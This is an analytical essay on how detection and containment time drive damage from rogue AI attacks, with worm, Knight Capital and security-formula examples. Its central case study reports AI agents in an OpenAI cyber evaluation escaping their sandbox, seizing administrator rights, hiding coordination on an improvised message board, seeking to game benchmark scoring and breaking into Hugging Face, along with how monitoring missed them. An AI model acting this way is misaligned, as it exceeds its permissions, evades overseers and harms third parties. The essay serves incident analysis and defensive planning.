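# Detection and containment time as a driver of damage from a rogue AI attack

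## What the time model of attack damage says

A rogue AI attack is harmful action by an AI system that its developer or operator did not authorise and would stop if they knew of it. The system might steal money, break into other companies' computers, shut down a power grid or help to release a disease. Unlike a thief who orders a model to rob a bank, the operator in a rogue AI attack is one of the defenders, and often the one best placed to switch the system off. Such attacks have begun to happen. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*.

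The literature on AI risk more often discusses the case in which nobody ever regains control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Gruetzemacher (2026) quotes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, reserves the term "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher treats these as separate cases, because if recovery is impossible, only work done beforehand, such as hardening infrastructure, can help. If recovery is extremely costly, defenders can still respond during the attack, and how long they take matters. A model of damage over time applies to the recoverable cases, since an attack that nobody can stop has no containment time. It also covers attacks too small to meet the Safety Report's definition.

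An attack can do great harm while falling far short of taking control. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds it plausible that AI systems will steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and that humans will nevertheless contain them. Supposing that power-seeking AI systems had already caused more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that their power-seeking would go on to disempower humanity permanently, which leaves a 60% chance that it would not. These are one person's guesses from 2021, and Carlsmith warned readers to hold them lightly. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate of an existential catastrophe from about 5% to more than 10%, so the 60% may be too high. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, call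 great damage that is difficult but possible to contain "bounded" loss of control.

Some people doubt that the middle ground is wide enough to matter. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, a LessWrong forum discussion, the original poster argued that hardly any level of capability lies between too weak to do frightening damage and "too smart to fail at takeover if it tried", and that a system in that narrow band would probably realise where it stood and wait. One commenter replied that the band looks narrow only if frightening damage means conquering a country; killing many people takes much less. Others described systems that would strike early anyway, such as one whose goals reach no further than the next hour, or one that has little to gain from waiting and gambles on a 1% chance of success. The replies are more convincing for estimating costs, because the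 original poster was looking for an event that would change most sceptics' minds, and an attack can cost its victims a great deal of money without doing that.

### The formula

The simplest estimate of what such an attack costs is a multiplication:

damage = damage rate × (detection time + containment time)

The damage rate is the harm done per unit of time while the attacker is active. It can be measured in dollars per hour, deaths per day or compromised machines per minute. Detection time runs from the attacker's first unauthorised act until a defender recognises that an attack is under way. Containment time runs from that recognition until the attacker can no longer act. Exposure time is the sum of the two.

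Containment requires less than destruction. Gruetzemacher describes it as cutting an AI system off from the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power it needs to operate. A contained system may survive, perhaps as a dormant copy on somebody's device, and removing it is a separate task. Exposure time still ends at containment, but it resumes if defenders restore the network while a working copy remains.

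Suppose an attacker does $2 million of damage an hour, and the defenders take 30 hours to notice the attack and another 10 to stop it. The exposure time is 40 hours and the damage is $80 million, of which $60 million is done before the defenders notice the attack. If they halve their detection time to 15 hours, exposure falls to 25 hours and damage to $50 million, saving $30 million. The same arithmetic shows how much halving each of the other inputs would save.

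| Change | Exposure time | Damage | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | $80 million | – |
| Detection time halved, to 15 hours | 25 hours | $50 million | $30 million |
| Containment time halved, to 5 hours | 35 hours | $70 million | $10 million |
| Damage rate halved, to $1 million an hour | 40 hours | $40 million | $40 million |

Halving the damage rate reduces damage more than halving the detection time, whatever numbers are chosen, because the damage rate multiplies the whole exposure time and detection time is only part of it.

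The multiplication is exact only if harm begins with the first unauthorised act, continues at a constant rate and stops at containment. These are strong assumptions. An attacker that spreads, for example, may do more harm in its last hour than in its first ten. Stix and colleagues argue that losses are greater when harm takes longer to interrupt, and they cite research on electricity blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises, in all of which longer episodes go with larger losses. This research supports the direction of the relation, but it does not establish that the twentieth hour does as much harm as the second, as a constant rate requires. Their twelve loss-of-control scenarios cannot settle the question either, because they used the same estimate of economic impact to rate both the severity of each scenario and the difficulty of interrupting it, so the two ratings were bound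 to rise together.

### Schwartau's rule

The practice of measuring computer security in units of time goes back to Winn Schwartau, a writer on information security. Schwartau (1998) set out the formulas in *Time-based security explained*, a journal article, and expanded them into a book the following year. Schwartau, in *Time Based Security*, traces the idea to long conversations with Bob Ayers, formerly of the US Defense Information Systems Agency, and to drawings on napkins in Warsaw. The rule at its centre is

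P > D + R

where P is protection time, the time for which a barrier holds an attacker off, D is detection time and R is reaction time, which corresponds to containment time. A system is secure if the barrier holds for longer than the defenders need to notice the attack and deal with it. Makers of bank vaults already worked this way, since they could state how long a cutting torch of a given temperature would take to get through the steel.

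Nobody could give such a figure for a computer network. In an article for Cyber Defense Magazine Schwartau lists the reasons: new flaws appear daily, administrators misconfigure good products or forget to switch them back on after maintenance, and a test of a network's defences holds only for the moment of the test. The cautious course, Schwartau concludes, is to set P at zero. The rule then cannot hold, because detection and reaction always take some time, and what remains is a measure of how insecure the system is:

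E = D + R

where E is exposure time. Schwartau's illustration is a jewellery shop with a plate-glass window. One blow of a hammer and the robbers are inside, so P is zero. The alarm trips within a second and the robbers count on two minutes before the police arrive. Exposure is 121 seconds, and the shop's risk is whatever a gang can carry off in that time. For a company network Schwartau allows 10 seconds for detection software to spot the intruder, two minutes to notify someone, five minutes for that person to reach a place where they can act, and two minutes to fix the problem. The total is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and the company has to work out for itself how much damage an intruder with unlimited access could do in that time. Put a figure on the damage per minute, and the result is the formula for attack damage given above.

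Setting P to zero is a worst case, since real barriers delay people. If the defenders can detect an attack while the attacker is still working on the barrier, the time available for doing harm is D + R − P, or zero if P is larger than D + R. In the example of the $80 million attack, a barrier that held for six hours would cut the damage to $68 million, as would detecting the attack six hours sooner. Zero is often a more accurate assumption for a rogue AI than for a burglar, because an AI system running on its operator's machines already has whatever access the operator gave it, as a dishonest employee does. Schwartau's nine-minute example explicitly excludes insiders.

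It is also unclear what protection time measures. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017), which turned Schwartau's idea into a formal game between an attacker and a defender, defines it as the time the attacker needs to carry out the attack successfully. In the paper's example, the co-pilot who hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2014, protection time runs until the plane reaches the co-pilot's chosen destination, well after the co-pilot took control. The two definitions have opposite consequences for a damage estimate. In the jewellery shop, protection ends when the glass breaks, and the owner loses more with every second after that. If protection ends when the attacker has finished, further delay adds no damage, so a defender who arrives an hour late has lost as much as one who arrives a week late.

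Farhang and Grossklags went through 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in a public database and found only five with an exact figure for the time between the break-in and the theft of data. Four of the five also had a usable figure for discovery, and in all four the theft came first: after 7 days versus 10 for discovery, 2 days versus 15, two weeks versus a month, and two months versus a year. They call this a very preliminary approximation, and four cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. The theft figure also marks only when data first left the victim's network. The thieves may have kept stealing until somebody noticed, in which case the later days added to the damage.

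### Three meanings of "main driver"

The claim that time is the main driver of damage may mean that damage responds strongly to time, that time accounts for most of the uncertainty about damage, or that time is the input defenders can most easily change. Evidence for one of these claims need not be evidence for the others.

The standard test of how strongly a result responds to an input is to change the input by a small percentage and see by what percentage the result changes. Hamby (1994), in *A Review of Techniques for Parameter Sensitivity Analysis of Environmental Models*, gives the ratio of the two percentages as the normalised sensitivity coefficient. For the $80 million attack, the coefficient is 0.75 for detection time and 0.25 for containment time. These add up to 1 for total exposure time, the same as the coefficient for the damage rate. The two are equal in the simple formula whatever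 numbers are used, so time can be the main driver in this sense only if damage grows faster than in proportion to the hours. The coefficients for detection and containment also depend on the starting point, a weakness of the method that Hamby notes. If the defenders had taken 10 hours to notice the attack and 30 to respond, the coefficients would have been 0.25 for detection and 0.75 for containment.

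How strongly an input affects the damage is separate from how much it contributes to the uncertainty in the damage. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (2025) adopts Saltelli's definition of sensitivity analysis as the study of how the uncertainty in a model's output divides among its inputs. Suppose an analyst knows the damage rate to within a factor of 2 in either direction and the exposure time only to within a factor of 10. Damage is the product of these two inputs, so if they are independent, the analyst can compare the variances of their logarithms. Time then accounts for about 92% of the uncertainty in the damage. If the two factors are swapped, time accounts for about 8%, even though the attack is the same. Hamby calls an input "sensitive" if the result responds to it and "important" if its own uncertainty adds much to the uncertainty of the result. An important input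 is always sensitive, but a sensitive input may be unimportant because its value is known precisely. For example, if an automatic cut-off ended every attack after exactly 40 hours, time would contribute nothing to the uncertainty, but each hour would still cost $2 million.

The claim that defenders can change time most easily is closest to what Schwartau had in mind. Schwartau (2000), writing in *Times Higher Education*, recommended faster detection and reaction because a company can measure both, and so can rely less on protection, which it cannot measure. This argument is about where to spend effort, and it could be right even if most of the variation between attacks came from the damage rate. But an operator can also lower the damage rate in advance. Stix and colleagues advise giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, and a system that can reach fewer accounts or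 machines will usually do less harm per hour. In the example, halving the damage rate was worth $40 million and halving detection time $30 million, so the better investment depends on what each would cost. Faster containment also has drawbacks, above all if it means cutting off networks or electricity that other people depend on.

An attack can fit some of the three meanings without fitting the others. Carlsmith mentions an AI system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Time might dominate both the size of the damage and the uncertainty about it, yet the defenders might have very little power to shorten it. If an attack instead does all its harm in the first minute, the defenders may find it easy to cut detection time from 30 hours to 15, but doing so will prevent no damage. Which of these cases a rogue AI attack would more closely resemble is an empirical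 question that can't be answered from the formula.

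## Marking when an attack starts, is noticed and ends

To measure exposure time, an analyst has to determine when the attack started, was noticed and ended, which is difficult. For the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, defensible choices of these dates give exposure times from 2.4 to 54 days. If damage accrues at a constant rate, the damage estimate varies by a factor of more than 20, even when analysts agree on the rate.

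OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent, meaning a single run of a model with access to tools, worked in an isolated environment that OpenAI meant to keep off the open internet. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat.

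Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged these messages and files on a message board they improvised on an internal server, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attackers were instances of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol itself for most of the reading and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had to reconstruct the time of each action, with only 20 exact timestamps to check their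 method against.

### The sequence of events

The chronology in OpenAI's technical report starts well before July. On 8 May an agent in a training run, stuck on a task that required files from the internet, tried to get online and failed. On 26 May other agents succeeded. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

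At 20:15 on 26 June (all times are UTC), agents gained administrator rights over the server that hosted the message board. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the server and caused an outage. On 5 July, responders investigating the outage found that the agents had administrator rights. The responders took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

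The agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset. At 04:38 on 11 July a Hugging Face production machine returned internal data to the agents for the first time, and at 16:07 they ran their first command on a worker, one of the machines that process uploaded datasets. In under 13 hours they went from that worker to administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). Just before 01:00 on 13 July they were copying Hugging Face's source code. Hugging Face shut them out later that day.

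The activity continued inside OpenAI. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that had served as message boards. OpenAI's summary dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but its table of events shows responders stopping runs the evening before. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the known workloads of the research model's family and locked away its weights, the files that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed.

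### When Hugging Face noticed, and what stopped the agents

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the attack was detected "earlier this week" but gives no day or hour. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later summary, which dates the last recovered action to 14:14 on Monday 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account of the same document, says Hugging Face's security team had cut network access by then. If "this week" began on Monday, Hugging Face recognised the attack between midnight and 14:14 that day. Its detection time, counted from the first return of internal data, was then between 43 and 58 hours, and its containment time was at most about 14 hours.

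Hugging Face's systems had picked up signs of the attack before anyone responded. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, writes that the software had combined the separate signals into a picture of an attack, but did not raise the alert's severity or page the on-call team. noze reports instead that nothing had connected the signals while the attack was running. Hugging Face's disclosure fits Hatagale's version better, since the company says there that correlating the signals exposed the intrusion. Hatagale and noze agree that the alert's severity stayed too low. The agents moved through the clusters over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week. That change suggests that part of the detection time may have been spent waiting over the weekend for someone to look.

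To stop the agents, Hugging Face cut their network access, revoked the stolen credentials and fixed the flaws they had used to get in. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to get the agents locked out of a Modal customer's machine they had been using as a base. Hugging Face then rebuilt the compromised machines, which made up roughly a third of its infrastructure according to SANS's *SEC536*, a course page on testing AI systems. Rebuilding adds to the cost of the attack but not to its exposure time.

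The attack had weakened before Hugging Face acted. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at once. All eleven agents that METR ranked as the main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR thinks an outside process killed the agents, because so many stopped together and its investigators saw none discussing a shared time when their budgets would run out. But METR does not know what the process was, and its investigators did not examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm that the runs broke off suddenly. OpenAI's table of key events lists no action by its responders between 6 and 19 July, so a deliberate defence looks unlikely. METR also attributes the decline to the agents finding little of use. It thinks they had mainly hoped to learn how ExploitGym scored their work, whereas Hugging Face believed they had come to steal the solutions.

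The daily counts of recovered actions, which noze takes from Hugging Face's timeline, rise and fall in the same way. The hourly rates below account for the incomplete first and last days.

| Day | Recovered actions | Actions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 176 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 79 |

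Activity on 11 July was nearly seven times the rate of the day before, but by 13 July it had fallen to a quarter of its peak. If the agents had kept up the pace of 11 July until 14:14 on 13 July, they would have taken about 12,200 actions over those last two days, but investigators recovered only 5,022. Most of that difference had a cause other than Hugging Face's defences.

The attack was still under way when Hugging Face ended it. Some of the agents that remained on 13 July recorded the lockout in their reasoning. One found that its credential no longer worked and reported this to the message board. Another attributed the failure to an overloaded service and decided to wait. Hugging Face's exposure therefore ended on 13 July, when the remaining agents lost access. But the defenders were lucky, which matters when using this case to predict a future attack. With the same detection and containment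 times but no mass stoppage of agents, the strongest phase could have lasted another 37 hours.

If every agent had stopped at 01:30 on 12 July, an analyst could have concluded from the attack's length only that Hugging Face needed more time than that to contain it. Recording 12 July as the containment date would have overstated the defenders' speed. A record of past attacks should therefore include why each attack ended as well as when.

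The counts measure the agents' effort, which is a poor guide to harm. Some 28% of the recovered actions fell on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had obtained anything from Hugging Face's production systems. By Hatagale's count, only 56 actions, about 0.3% of the total, took data out. The agents copied source code on 13 July, the day with the fewest actions. The record is also incomplete, because Hugging Face rebuilt it largely from logs it retrieved from the agents' outside base during its response. The agents may therefore have continued to act after the last recovered action.

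### Recorded, understood and acted on

In this incident, people and machines repeatedly recorded evidence of an attack without anyone treating it as one. It helps to date three stages of detection separately: when a system or a person recorded a signal, when somebody understood what it meant, and when somebody with the authority to act decided to do so.

The alert on 27 June came no more than 28 hours after the agents gained administrator rights. The responders correctly identified which evaluation had caused it and how the agents were communicating, but they let the evaluation continue. Their decision is easier to understand because an evaluation that asks agents to attack software can be expected to set off security tools even when it is working as intended. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

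The responders acted a week later, but what their colleagues had learned in June had not reached everyone who needed it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not realise on 5 and 6 July that the message board existed, or why it mattered that agents were communicating. They treated the event as a server compromise and repaired the server. Evaluations restarted the next day, and the agents set up a new message board on 8 July.

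For several days, each company also knew only part of what had happened. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some Hugging Face credentials that it had found in its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned only then that Hugging Face had already revoked them, because somebody had used them in the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up an OpenAI hostname. Yet OpenAI had begun stopping the runs on the evening of 19 July, without knowing about the connection. Defenders can contain an attack before they know its full extent, so an analyst who dates recognition to when they fully understood the attack will put it too late.

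Whether detection or containment looks slow depends on when the attack is counted as recognised. About 23 days passed between the agents gaining administrator rights on 26 June and the first runs being stopped on 19 July, including the clean-up in early July. If the alert of 27 June counts as recognition, detection took about a day and containment about three weeks. If recognition came only with the alert of 19 July, detection took more than 22 days and containment five and a half hours. Under the first reading, the main need is for better rules about when to stop a run, and under the second, it is for better monitoring. The first reading is closer to what happened in June, because the staff had the main facts but lacked a reason, or a rule, to treat them as an emergency. It does not fit the period after 8 July, for which OpenAI reports no alert until 19 July.

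OpenAI has since tried to shorten each step. Its monitors now read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. If the staff it pages cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which means more interruptions from false alarms. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, this is the company's own judgement about a system it expanded after learning what these agents had done, and the page would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

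The agents also did a good deal of their damage to OpenAI's security in the last few hours before containment. Between the alert at 12:03 on 19 July and the first stopped runs at 17:37, they read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. Those five and a half hours were only 2% of the time since 8 July.

### Choosing the marks

The incident offers at least six clocks.

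| Clock | Start | End | Exposure time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's systems | 11 July: first internal data returned | 13 July: last recovered action | 2.4 days |
| Campaign recovered by Hugging Face | 9 July: first recovered action | 13 July: last recovered action | 4.5 days |
| OpenAI's control of its agents | 8 July: renewed internet access | 19 July: first runs stopped | 11.7 days |
| OpenAI's control of the model family | 8 July: renewed internet access | 29 July: last known version shut down | 21 days |
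| Since the June alert | 27 June: alert | 19 July: first runs stopped | 22 days |
| Since the first missed signal | 26 May: internet access observed | 19 July: first runs stopped | 54 days |

The victim's clock is the right one for estimating the damage to Hugging Face, and it matches the dwell times that security companies publish. Dubach (2026) notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face had to correct its wording to distinguish the campaign of about four and a half days from the two and a half days that the agents spent inside its infrastructure. Using the longer figure would nearly double the estimated damage. The damage rate and the exposure time also have to belong to the same victim. Multiplying Hugging Face's hourly losses by OpenAI's 11.7 days would overstate the total almost fivefold, because for most of that time the agents had either not yet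 broken into Hugging Face or had already lost access to it.

The developer's clock suits questions about control: how long a company can go without knowing what its own models are doing, and how much harm they could do to all their targets combined in that time. Whether it should stop on 19 July or 29 July depends on the harm in question. Stopping the ExploitGym runs halted the attacking agents. A version of the model that nobody had yet shut down could in principle have resumed the attack, though OpenAI describes it as carrying little traffic and does not report that it attacked anything. The later date is therefore a cautious choice for judging when the danger had passed, but a poor one for calculating damage by multiplying the attack's duration by a damage rate.

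Measuring from a missed signal shows how long OpenAI had a chance to prevent the attack. The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the first internal data left Hugging Face, and the observation of 26 May came more than six weeks before. Hugging Face's production systems suffered no known harm during those weeks, so an estimate of its losses should not include them. Stopping the June run might not have protected Hugging Face, because the July agents got out through a different flaw after OpenAI had rebuilt the server. But OpenAI reports that the research model had been in training while the earlier message board and internet access were available, so intervening earlier might have changed what it learned to do.

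The start mark should be the first unauthorised act against the party whose losses are being measured, whether or not that act succeeded or did any harm. The start can still be disputed under this definition. On 10 July an agent tested the exposed credentials and confirmed that they gave write access to Hugging Face, 19 hours before any internal data came back. Exposure time is about 77 hours if counted from the test, and 58 if counted from the first return of data. Because the test was plainly unauthorised, 77 hours is the better figure for exposure. The 58-hour figure is more suitable for multiplying by a rate of harm inside the production systems. Agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, but OpenAI has found no evidence linking that episode to the July intrusion.

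Two such episodes count as one attack if the second relies on something carried over from the first. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left behind, so they were part of the same attack even though they were different agents. The clean-up of 5 and 6 July removed the agents' access and erased their messages, so an analyst adding up exposure should start a second episode on 8 July and leave out the roughly two days in between, when three known attempts to reach outside addresses failed.

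Even when analysts agree on which events mark an attack's start, detection and end, records may give different times for those events. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents were running commands on the outside machine they used as a base from 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first such command to 08:30. This difference of about four and a half hours is small compared with the difference between 2.4 and 54 days, but it would make the estimate useless for an attack that lasted only an hour.

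## Choosing how damage grows while the attacker is active

After fixing the start and end of an attack, an analyst still has to convert the hours between them into damage. The result depends heavily on whether the damage rate stays constant. A 48-hour attack that starts at $1 million an hour does $48 million of damage at a constant rate and $2.2 billion if the rate doubles every six hours.

Write r(t) for the damage rate t hours after the start. In a short interval dt the attacker does r(t) dt of damage, and adding up the intervals over the exposure time T gives the total:

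D = ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt

If damage grows at a constant rate r0, the total is r0 × T, as in the original formula. Sudden harm and harm that continues after containment need to be modeled separately.

### Exponential growth

Growth is exponential when an attacker expands in proportion to the size it has already reached, for example because every machine it takes over helps it to take over others. The rate is then r(t) = r0 e^(gt), where g is the growth rate per hour, and the integral is

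D = (r0/g)(e^(gT) − 1)

The damage rate has doubled when e^(gt) equals 2, so the doubling time is ln 2/g, or about 0.69/g. If the doubling time is six hours, g is 0.1155 per hour. With a starting rate of $1 million an hour, r0/g is $8.66 million. A 24-hour attack goes through four doublings, so e^(gT) is 16 and the damage is 15 × $8.66 million, or about $130 million. A 48-hour attack goes through eight doublings, and the damage is 255 × $8.66 million, or about $2.2 billion. At a constant $1 million an hour, the totals would be $24 million and $48 million.

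About half of the $2.2 billion in damage comes in the last six hours, which is one doubling time. Defenders who stop the attack six hours earlier, at 42 hours, therefore avoid about half the damage, whereas at the constant rate they would avoid $6 million. The share is very close to half once an attack has run for several doubling times.

If the defenders take 30 hours to notice this attack and another 10 to stop it, about 69% of the damage happens during the containment time, compared with 25% if damage accrued at a constant rate. Even so, cutting an hour from detection time prevents as much damage as cutting an hour from containment time, because either one ends the attack an hour sooner and so removes its most damaging hour. Cutting detection time may prevent more, since a smaller attack is often easier to stop.

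Under exponential growth, exposure time is the main driver of damage, in the sense that damage responds to it most strongly. The sensitivity coefficient for exposure time, which is 1 at a constant rate, rises to about 3.0 after 24 hours and 5.6 after 48, while the coefficient for the starting rate stays at 1. Damage is nearly as sensitive to the growth rate as to exposure time. The 48-hour attack does $5.6 billion of damage if the doubling time is five hours and $1.2 billion if it is seven, so an analyst who is unsure of the doubling time by one hour in either direction is unsure of the damage by a factor of almost five.

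### Caps on the total and caps on the rate

Damage from an attack eventually stops growing. If the attacker's targets are worth $1 billion altogether, the exponential curve reaches that cap after about 41 hours. Cutting exposure from 72 hours to 48 then saves nothing, but cutting it from 48 to 36 saves about $455 million.

However, a limit on the number of targets does not always cap total damage. It does if the attacker wipes each machine once, because eventually there is nothing left to destroy. But if the attacker keeps machines out of service, their owners lose money every hour until somebody stops it, so running out of targets caps only the rate of damage. Suppose the rate doubles every six hours until it reaches $32 million an hour, after 30 hours, and then stays there. Cutting exposure from 72 hours to 48 would then save $768 million.

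| Exposure time | Constant rate | Exponential, no cap | Exponential, total capped at $1 billion | Exponential, rate capped at $32 million an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $6 million | $8.7 million | $8.7 million | $8.7 million |
| 24 hours | $24 million | $130 million | $130 million | $130 million |
| 48 hours | $48 million | $2.2 billion | $1 billion | $844 million |
| 72 hours | $72 million | $35 billion | $1 billion | $1.6 billion |

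### Knight Capital: a roughly constant rate

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. Its staff faced a problem similar to that of defenders in a rogue AI attack, although the software was not AI. Their own system was acting quickly against their wishes, and they did not know how to stop it.

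The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock-market regulator, traces the loss to a software update. A technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. The eighth still held an old trading routine, and orders meant for the new code triggered it. Years earlier, Knight had moved the function that signalled when the routine had bought or sold enough, so the server kept sending orders. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

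The fault did not compound, because a bad trade did not help the server make more of them. Martens (2012), a Wall Street blogger, quotes an analysis by the market-data firm Nanex of trading in one of the stocks. The trades alternated between buying at the higher quoted price and selling at the lower one, which lost about 15 cents on each pair, 40 times a second. A system that repeats the same small loss at the same speed does damage at a constant rate.

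Popper (2012), in the New York Times, put the cost at $10 million a minute. That figure is an average, the total loss divided by the duration, and other evidence suggests that the pace changed. Knight's staff, while trying to fix the problem, removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and the old routine started up on those as well. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, also of the New York Times, compared the New York Stock Exchange's trading volume that morning with its average over the previous seven days. Volume was 12% higher in the first minute and 116% higher by the third. It peaked at 9:58, 28 minutes after the market opened, at six times the average. These figures include everybody's trading, so they are only a rough guide to Knight's. But if Knight's losses also built up towards the half-hour, stopping the system halfway through the 45 minutes would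 have saved more than half of the $460 million.

Treating the loss as money lost minute by minute is also a simplification. Over the 45 minutes, Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, made up of $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them, and the final loss depended on the prices at which it could close those positions. A constant rate is still a reasonable first approximation, because the positions grew with the number of trades and the trades did not themselves cause more trades.

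Most of Knight's exposure time was containment time. Senior staff saw large positions accumulating when the market opened, and the exchange contacted the firm within minutes. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the faulty trades, but according to the SEC, the firm had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about one second. A working limit would have kept the damage to a tiny fraction of the actual loss, however slowly the staff reacted.

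### Code Red and Slammer: growth that levels off

The best measurements of exponential growth in an attack come from computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over a network. Code Red, which infected web servers running Microsoft software in July 2001, came in two versions that differed in little more than how they picked their targets. A bug in the first version made every infected machine try the same series of internet addresses, so new copies mostly tried addresses that earlier copies had already tried. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) describes this version's spread as linear and says that it never reached many machines. The second version, which appeared on 19 July, generated different random addresses on each machine, and it spread exponentially.

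To model the second version, Staniford and colleagues let a be the fraction of vulnerable machines already infected and K the number of others that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts hit machines that it has already infected, and only the fraction 1 − a of them can succeed. The infected fraction therefore grows at the rate

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

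This is the logistic equation. While a is small, 1 − a is close to 1 and growth is roughly exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/K. As a approaches 1, growth slows towards zero. The paper fits the curve to the number of probes that reached one organisation's network each hour and finds K to be about 1.8 per hour, so the early doubling time is about 23 minutes.

In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy measured the same outbreak using a much larger block of unused addresses, where almost any sudden flood of traffic had to come from the worm. They counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in less than 14 hours. Infections grew exponentially from 11:00 to 16:30 UTC, new infections peaked at about 2,000 a minute, and the spread then slowed until midnight, when the worm was programmed to stop.

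Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003, spread far faster. The worm fitted into a single packet, and an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its internet connection allowed, without waiting for replies. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. After about three minutes, growth slowed because the copies were competing for bandwidth, well before the worm ran out of targets. Within 10 minutes it had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines, and at least 75,000 in all.

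These doubling times need checking before they go into the formula. The Slammer study equates a doubling time of 8.5 seconds with each machine infecting seven others a minute. But sixty seconds divided by seven, about 8.6 seconds, is the average time one machine needs to infect another. The whole population doubles sooner because newly infected machines also infect others. At seven infections a minute, the logistic equation gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds. The same study's figure for Code Red, 37 minutes, is also longer than the 23 minutes implied by Staniford's fit, and using the average infection time as the doubling time would explain most of that gap. If the 8.5 seconds was instead measured directly, the infection rate must have been nearer five a minute than seven. In one minute, a population that doubles every 8.5 seconds grows about 130-fold, while one that doubles every 5.9 seconds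 grows about 1,100-fold.

Growth rates also depend on how many targets are left. When Code Red became active again on 1 August 2001, Staniford and colleagues measured K at about 0.7, which lengthened the doubling time to 59 minutes. They inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to just under 40% of the July figure as owners installed the fix. But Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of that day, 77% of the July total, so the true fall was probably smaller. The slower growth gave defenders more time, but the worm still reached most of its July total because it had all day to spread.

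### From infections to damage

These studies measured infections, so an estimator still has to decide what each infection costs. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, wrote that "little damage was actually inflicted", since the worm did no significant harm to the machines it infected. Yet their later study with claffy cites an estimate of $2.6 billion for recovering from Code Red and Code Red II, an unrelated worm that followed it. Both can be true if most of the cost came from finding and repairing machines. An owner pays for that roughly once per machine, so the total cost grows with the number of infected machines and levels off when that number does.

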